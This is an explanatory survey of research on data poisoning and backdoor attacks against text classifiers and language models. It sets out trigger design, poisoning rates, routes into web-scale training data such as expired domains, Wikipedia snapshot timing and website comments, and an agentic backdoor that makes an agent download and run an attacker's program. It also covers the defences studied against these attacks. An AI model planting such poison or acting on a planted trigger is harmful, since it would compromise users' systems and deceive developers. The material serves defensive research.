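Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in an LSTM trained on 10,000 IMDB reviews. They copied negative reviews, inserted the same unrelated sentence at a random place in each, and labelled the copies positive. With 100 copies (ε = 1%), the network classified 82% to 95% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the sentence. The longest of the three sentences tested worked best. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 84.0% to 84.4%, compared with 84.5%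 for a clean network. The attack's success rate was 58% to 78% with 50 copies and more than 96% with 200.

The attack needs no optimisation, and the attacker doesn't have to know the network, the training algorithm or most of the data. But the attacker must control the labels and get the sentence into every review the model is to misclassify. That suits a spammer, who writes the messages, better than someone who wants to change how a model classifies other people's reviews. The planted reviews are also easy to recognise because the inserted sentence often interrupts another one, and a search for long phrases that recur across reviews would probably find all the copies.

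The same two researchers later proposed a defence. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, look for words that affect the network unusually strongly:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. Score each word in each training review by how much the network's internal state changes when it reads the word, plus how much the final state changes if the word is missing.
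3. List the five highest-scoring words in each review.
4. Find the most suspicious word across all the lists, delete every review that lists it, and retrain.

In step 4, Chen and Dai group the lists by the reviews' labels and rank each word by

average score × log₁₀ m × log₁₀(s/m),

where m is the number of lists the word appears on and s depends on the size of the dataset. The two logarithms favour words that recur often, but not words that turn up everywhere. With their setting for IMDB, a word on 500 lists has its average score multiplied by about 11, a word on five lists by about 4, and a word on only one list by zero.

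The test used the full IMDB training set with 500 poisoned reviews and tried six trigger sentences in turn. The method removed 98% to 100% of the poisoned reviews, and up to a tenth of the reviews it deleted were genuine. The attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to between 10% and 15%, about what would be expected from a network with an ordinary error rate of 13%. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the clean network's. On data with no poison, the method deleted 0.9% of the reviews and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

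Chen and Dai assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor. Their defence picks out one suspicious word, so it would probably miss a second backdoor triggered by a different sentence. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and varied the wording.

Other defences check each text when the model is in use, instead of checking the training data. *RAP* (2021) describes two. ONION uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is and deletes any word whose removal makes the text much more predictable, since a stray nonsense word may be a trigger. STRIP makes several altered copies of the text and flags the original if the model's output hardly varies across them, because a trigger keeps forcing the same label.

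### Backdoors in downloaded weights

Most developers of text classifiers start from a pretrained model such as BERT and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers an attacker who publishes altered BERT weights for others to download. The victim fine-tunes them on clean data, so there is no poison for a data filter to find. The attacker also doesn't need to keep the poisoned fraction small, because they prepare the weights with a separate dataset. In these experiments, half of that dataset contained a trigger.

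Fine-tuning might overwrite the backdoor, so Kurita and colleagues penalised weights at which the gradients of the backdoor and the fine-tuning task pointed in opposite directions. They also used rare words as triggers. The embedding of a word that hardly occurs in the victim's data has a gradient close to zero, so fine-tuning leaves it almost as the attacker set it.

The table shows results for three tasks, with an attacker who has either the victim's own dataset or a public one for a similar task. The sentiment scores are accuracy, and the scores for the other two tasks are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

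| Task | Success with the victim's data | Success with similar data | Clean model's score | Poisoned models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 100% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.2–92.4 |
| Toxic comments | 100% | 97–100% | 80.2 | 79.3–80.9 |
| Spam (Enron) | 58% | 61% | 99.0 | 98.8 with the victim's data, 68.8 with similar data |

Spam was the hardest case. A simpler version of the attack reached 97% on spam, but it reduced the F1 score to 41, which any victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains such strong signals, like repeated get-rich-quick offers, that a few trigger words can't outweigh them. Yet in the linear SVM experiments, 3% poison reduced accuracy more on Enron than on any other dataset. The models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a dataset on which poisoning easily lowers overall accuracy may still be hard to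 backdoor.

Triggers can be real words as well as nonsense. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the model labeled as positive every negative test sentence that contained one of the names, and its accuracy was 92%.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches weakens the backdoor. On film reviews, these settings reduced the attack's success rate to between 50% and 63%, but they also lowered a clean model's accuracy by about two points, to 90.9%. The change was less effective on toxic comments, where the attack still succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. On the spam data, the higher learning rate made training unstable.

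Kurita and colleagues also propose a test that does not reduce the model's accuracy. The defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and counts how often it changes the label. Rare words that change the label very often are suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly for sentiment and toxicity, but less so for spam. The test would miss a trigger made of several words. Developers can also compare a model file's checksum with the one its publisher lists, which shows whether the copy was altered but not whether the publisher poisoned the original.

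### Poison that never mentions the phrase

If a model wrongly labels sentences about a certain film as positive, a defender can search the training data for the film's title. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) designed poison that this search would miss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 67,439 sentences and sentence fragments from SST. When they planted 50 mislabelled examples containing the title, less than 0.1% of the data, the model classified all 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive. When they instead planted 50 examples that shared no words with the title, the model still misclassified 49 of the 100. The rate varied among the three phrases they tried. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

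Such an example could not work in the same way on a bag-of-words SVM, where a planted review directly affects only the weights of the words it contains. A neural network first turns each text into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every text, so training on one text changes its output on others, even if they have no words in common.

Suppose the network's last layer receives two numbers for each text. A planted text produces (2, 1) and a sentence about the film produces (1, 2). To fit the planted text's positive label, a small training step adds (0.2, 0.1) to the last layer's weights. The film sentence's score rises by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. The score of an unrelated review that produces (1, −2) stays the same, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0. The attacker looks for texts that have a large effect on the scores of sentences containing the phrase and little effect on other scores.

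Training changes every layer of a real network, so similarity in the last layer is only part of the explanation. Wallace and colleagues found that, before poisoning, many of the planted examples were further from the film sentences in the model's internal representation than ordinary training examples were. They searched for effective texts by estimating how one training step on each candidate would change the model's answers about the film. An attacker can't see the victim's weights, so the researchers made these estimates on several models of their own with the same architecture as the victim's, which an attacker would have to guess correctly.

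The method was weaker on models that generate text. After training on about 50,000 online comments with 150 planted ones, a language model produced negative text about a chosen phone in nearly 20% of its continuations. In translation from German, 150 planted examples among 160,239 made the model mistranslate the name of a drink more than 40% of the time. However, the planted examples in the translation test could share one word with the target phrase.

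An attacker who chooses a common name as the trigger phrase doesn't need to alter any inputs, because other people will write the name anyway. Classifiers that screen requests to language models can fail this way too. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports poisoned safety classifiers that wrongly flagged about 98% of queries naming one AI product, but fewer than 1% of general queries.

Wallace and colleagues tried three defences, one of which relied on the planted texts often being garbled. It used the language model GPT-2 to rank the training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A person who read the 622 sentences with the highest perplexity, out of 6,970 full sentences, would find only 18 of the 50 planted examples, because genuine reviews also contain plenty of odd sentences. Fluency filters fail completely if the planted texts are fluent. *Backdoor-Powered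 Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes an attack in which the poisoned examples had lower average perplexity than the clean ones.

The second defence ranked training examples by how close they were, in the model's internal representation, to the test sentences the model got wrong. A person had to inspect 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the training set, to find 42 of the 50 planted examples. This defence also requires the defender to know the phrase already. The third was to stop training early, because ordinary accuracy levels off before the attack reaches full strength. This lowers accuracy somewhat, and a defender who doesn't know the phrase can't measure the attack's progress to decide when to stop.

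### Instruction tuning carries poison to new tasks

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on many tasks written as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. Developers collect much of the training data from users and public contributors. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoned examples in a few tasks would affect a model's behavior on others. They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and planted poisoned examples in five of the datasets.

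With 100 mislabelled examples in its training data, the three-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing a chosen film character's name as positive, averaged over 13 tasks it had not been trained on. With 100 correctly labelled examples the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. Accuracy on texts without the name did not change.

Each dataset supplied only about 500 examples, so the 100 planted ones made up roughly 2% of the combined data, twice the share that Dai and Chen needed. The study shows that 100 planted examples can affect many tasks, but it does not show that 100 would be enough in a much larger dataset.

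Wan and colleagues chose their poison by reasoning about a bag-of-words classifier. Under the logistic loss, a text with a positive label raises the weight of a phrase it contains x times at a rate of

x / (1 + e^s),

where s is the text's score. A text that scores −2 has about seven times the effect of one that scores +2. This explains how correctly labelled poison can work, since a lukewarm positive review that the model takes for a negative one still pushes the weight strongly. The linear rule helped the poison spread across tasks, even in language models with billions of parameters. On new toxicity tasks, examples chosen this way had a success rate of 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for random mislabelled ones. On new sentiment tasks, the random examples did better, at 83.8% against 69.2%.

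The table shows how three defences affected the three-billion-parameter model with 100 mislabelled examples. The normal training run made ten passes through the data.

| Defence | Success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

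The loss filter caught half the poison only because Wan and colleagues measured the loss after two passes through the training data. By the sixth pass the model had learned the planted examples, and catching half of them would have meant deleting 53% of the data, compared with 22% if the loss had been measured before any fine-tuning. A defender who doesn't know about the poison can't tell when best to measure the loss. The test also used only mislabelled examples, and Koh and colleagues had already shown on linear classifiers that an attacker can choose poison with a low loss.

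Using a smaller model does not reliably protect against poisoning. With correctly labelled poison, the attack's success rate was 24.8% on the 770-million-parameter model, less than half the rate on the larger one. But in a second experiment, Wan and colleagues planted examples that made models give useless answers to any task mentioning the name, and the smallest model lost more than the 11-billion-parameter model, an average of 36.9 points compared with 25.0.

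Other attacks spread in a similar way. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through a single dataset that carried over to more than ten unseen tasks and survived further fine-tuning on other data.

### Defences for current instruction-tuned models

*PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark of poisoning attacks that target particular tasks in instruction-tuned models, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a way to audit models for these attacks.

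Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose MB-Defense, a method in which the defender also plants backdoors. The defender picks four meaningless triggers, pairs each with a string of random words as the answer, and inserts each pair into 1% of the training data. The model then tends to treat the attacker's and defender's triggers alike, and each kind sometimes produces the other's response. The defender then trains the model on 128 clean examples to answer normally even when the defender's triggers are present. Because the model has partly merged the two kinds of trigger, this also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

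Kim and Lee tested attacks that made a model rude or made it refuse to answer whenever a trigger appeared. The table gives the success rates of the rudeness attack on Llama2-7B.

| Type of trigger | No defence | ONION | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 53.7% | 0.0% |

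ONION works best against triggers that are a single odd word and does little against a fluent sentence or an unusual sentence structure. It lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to four points in these tests. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with a rare word that triggered refusals, ONION raised the attack's success rate from 42% to 61%. Training the poisoned Llama model further on the 128 clean examples removed the writing-style backdoor, but the other three still worked at least 80% of the time.

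MB-Defense also lowers accuracy on ordinary instructions. After the rudeness attack and the defence, Qwen3-8B answered 77% to 81% of them correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. Part of that drop came from the attack, since the poisoned model scored 78% to 85% without any defence.

In all the main tests, the attacker replaced 20% of the 52,000 training examples, or about 10,400. This left one poisoned example for every four clean ones (ε = 25%). Kim and Lee started from 30%, following earlier work, and also tried 10%, but judged the attack too weak at that level and settled on 20%. At 10%, the rudeness attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded about 12% of the time when the trigger was a rare word or a writing style, and 64% to 70% of the time with the other two triggers.

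Wan and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of only about 2%, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning matters more than their share. Tests of MB-Defense at a 20% rate therefore don't show whether it would remove a backdoor planted with only a hundred examples.

Kim and Lee also did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to keep the backdoor separate from the defender's triggers. They did test an attack triggered by a natural phrase at the start of a request. Without any change to the defence's settings, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to zero for rudeness and from 89% to 1% for refusals. But the settings matter a great deal. On a smaller model, four defensive triggers kept every rudeness attack at or below 0.5%. With six, success rates ranged from 39% to 97%,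 and with only one, the sentence-structure attack succeeded 99% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure these rates, so they can't check whether the chosen number of triggers works.

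## Large language models: a fixed number of documents instead of a percentage

Developers pretrain a large language model on billions or trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web, before fine-tuning it on smaller, more carefully chosen data. To poison 3% of the training data, as in the IMDB attack, an attacker would have to write about 8 billion tokens for a training set of 260 billion. In 2025 researchers found that a simple backdoor takes only about 250 documents, and that this number hardly changes as the model and its training set grow. The result applies to backdoors, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't hold for attacks that cause errors on ordinary inputs.

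### Getting data into a training set

Some of the largest image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. People who train on them have to download the pictures themselves, often years after the list was made. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. They bought a few of the expired domains to count visitors, without serving any poison, and over six months recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have tampered with. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

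Researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted 60% of the time.

Language models learn from snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site takes on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying its articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can still get the edit into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

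In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through the comment sections of ordinary websites, which give an attacker far more pages to choose from. The attacker needs only a program that posts comments, but a comment has no effect unless it survives the developer's processing. To estimate how often comments would survive, the researchers took 181,857 saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most pretraining text. They replaced existing comments in these copies with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

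- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- In 71.9% of those, the planted comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the converted pages passed all the filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a language filter let through 40.4% of the rest, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what remained.

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 planted pages into the dataset. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the post. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments spam protection would stop. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

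### 72 models and three amounts of poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination.

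The backdoor makes a model write gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger, a short made-up tag. Each poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

Souly and colleagues measured success by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is hard to predict, so it has a high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text noticeably breaks down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

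The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows the poisoned fraction of training tokens for each model size, at 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Clean tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
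| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.0003% |

The fraction of poisoned documents did not determine the outcome. For the smallest model, 100 documents were not enough, even though they made up 0.0014% of its data, nearly nine times the fraction that worked on the largest model.

The IMDB attack used 750 reviews, three times the 250 documents used against language models, but its poisoned fraction was 3%, more than 18,000 times the 0.00016% in the last row. The attacks had different goals, so this ratio doesn't show how much easier language models are to poison. The 750 reviews nearly doubled a classifier's error on ordinary reviews, whereas the 250 documents trained a model to give one response to one string and left its other text normal. Dai and Chen's backdoor, which took 100 copied IMDB reviews with an added sentence,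 is a closer match to the language model attack.

### Changing the ratio and the order

Full pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat for many variations, so Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training. This time, the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success rate after a given number of poisoned examples was about the same at every share. But when they packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples used in a single training step, the model needed more of them in total to learn the attack. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. An attacker's documents would normally be spread thinly through a web-scale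 dataset, so this effect should rarely matter in practice.

To test whether the order of the data mattered, the researchers gave the model batches of only poisoned examples about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and near the end. Four batches were enough to plant the backdoor each time, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no clear difference. Those four batches held about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, which fits the finding about batches crowded with poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

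### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with the formula

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. The number does grow, but extremely slowly, hence "near-constant" in the paper's title. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

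GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

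The order of the poisoned and clean examples also mattered more than in the Pythia tests. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

### Why the count matters for a backdoor

In SpamBayes, the spam filter attacked in 2008, the number of poisoned emails can matter more than their share of the inbox. If no good email contains a certain word, a single spam email containing it raises the word's raw score to 1, the strongest sign of spam, however large the inbox is. But if a tenth of all good emails contain the word, an attacker facing an inbox ten times as large needs ten times as many emails to raise the score by the same amount.

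Like the word that no good email contains, a backdoor trigger doesn't appear in clean documents, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it. Clean documents still have some effect because a neural network uses the same weights for all text, which may be why long training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Larger models also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this helps offset the lower proportion of poisoned documents in their training data.

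Attacking a model's behavior on ordinary inputs is like using a common word as the trigger, because every clean example counteracts the poison. The 2017 bound limits the damage for a linear SVM behind a fixed filter. Under its assumptions, poison can raise the average loss on clean data by at most ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, times the highest loss a poisoned example can have under the weights learned from clean data alone. If that highest loss is 5.5, 250 poisoned reviews among 25,000 clean ones can raise the average loss by at most 0.055. Among 25 million clean reviews, the limit is 0.000055. The same 250 reviews could still plant a backdoor, because clean reviews don't contain the trigger and the backdoor therefore barely affects their average loss.

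No such bound covers large language models, but some evidence points the same way. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how much poison raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase is approximately

C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. A fixed number of documents would therefore do less and less harm in a growing training set, unless the larger model were sensitive enough to make up for it.

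In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning when the poison shifts a model's general attitudes. Their poison made models fond of a chosen person, country or religion, without any trigger. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A commenter on the researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, explained that this differs from the 250-document result because clean examples counteract a general change in behaviour but not a response to a rare trigger.

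### Would 250 documents plant something harmful?

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues' pretraining test produced gibberish, not data theft, and that the test does not show that 250 documents could plant a more complex behaviour in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments produced a harmful behaviour, but the attacker had access to the fine-tuning dataset, which is smaller and usually better guarded than pretraining data.

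Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor through pretraining data alone. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

One of the triggers was a company name in a file path, which could occur naturally in a user's request. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained this trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so for 10.5%.

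The wording of the poisoned documents greatly affected the attack's success. The successful documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

But a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500, still ten times the number in the gibberish attack, the largest agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. A harmful pretraining backdoor is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to create one.

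### Larger models

No later study appears to have repeated the 250-document pretraining test on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens, and 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Souly and colleagues found no sign that the number of documents needed starts to rise, but extending their results to models and datasets that large is a guess.

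Smaller experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' study, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. But they did not increase the amount of training text with model size, so their experiment does not test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents keeps working as datasets grow.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate at which the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the promoted company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Instruction tuning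 lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without poison. This poison has no trigger, so ordinary training data may counteract it more easily.

### Does safety training remove the backdoor?

Souly and colleagues did not give their gibberish models the safety training that a commercial chatbot receives. They did try to remove the German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo. But the test favoured the defender, who knew what the backdoor did and could train directly against it.

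Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested poisoned models with more realistic training. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on helpful and harmless answers and on human preferences. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived this later training when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. That is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A backdoor meant to make the models obey harmful requests did not survive, even when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

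Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived a longer training process. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive the first two of these stages, but that study did not test this. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how directly later training contradicts it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests contradicts a backdoor that makes it obey them, while ordinary command-line tasks may never show the model that a certain file path should not trigger a download.

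### Filtering and source records

If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a filter has to find a few hundred pages among many millions. A filter that misses some can still help, because 100 documents were too few in the pretraining tests. But an attacker who expects a filter to remove 99% of the poison can plant 25,000 documents and still have 250 left. The filter also has to keep genuine pages, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a collection of 260 million documents, it would discard 260,000 of them.

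Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters could detect gibberish but that most filters would miss false claims in fluent English. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Their figure of 190,000 pages is therefore not the number needed to plant the gibberish backdoor. They measured how often fluent comments of about 37 words got through, while the documents in the 250-document study were much longer and mostly nonsense.

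They suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page, or remove them. Developers could also record where each text came from and give less weight to pages that anyone can write on. Comparing copies of a page from different dates would show which parts are new. Website owners could require an account to comment and limit how often each account can post.

According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report highlights the 250-document result as evidence that larger datasets do not dilute the risk of poisoning.

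### Checksums and delayed snapshots

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If the method is secure, an attacker can't make a different file with the same code. If the curators of an image list publish a checksum for every image, a downloader can reject any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added checksums. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no checksums.

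Websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, and a checksum check rejects those pictures too. Of the 3.3 million images in an older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Checksums also don't help if the file was already poisoned when the curators first saw it.

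For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, or waiting before publishing a snapshot so that trusted editors can correct it. Of the edits that editors eventually undo, about half are undone within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would remove most vandalism. The delay would work less well for neglected articles and in languages with few editors.

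### Poison that an informed filter misses

The examples in *Phantom Transfer* look like short answers to ordinary questions. To make them, Draganov and colleagues told a language model to love a certain person, country or religion while answering unrelated prompts, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

The researchers then told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. The filter flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although similar filters had caught every example in several older attacks. Paraphrasing all the answers with another model also did not reliably stop the attack. The researchers cannot say which features of the text carry the preference, so a defender doesn't know what to look for.

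In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning dataset was poisoned, so the threat is a supplier who provides a whole dataset rather than an outsider who plants a few web pages. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also examine the model after training. When they asked poisoned models directly about their favourite things, a judging model flagged something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

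Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions as well. Their backdoored agent has to run a command to do harm, whatever the trigger. Developers can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones.
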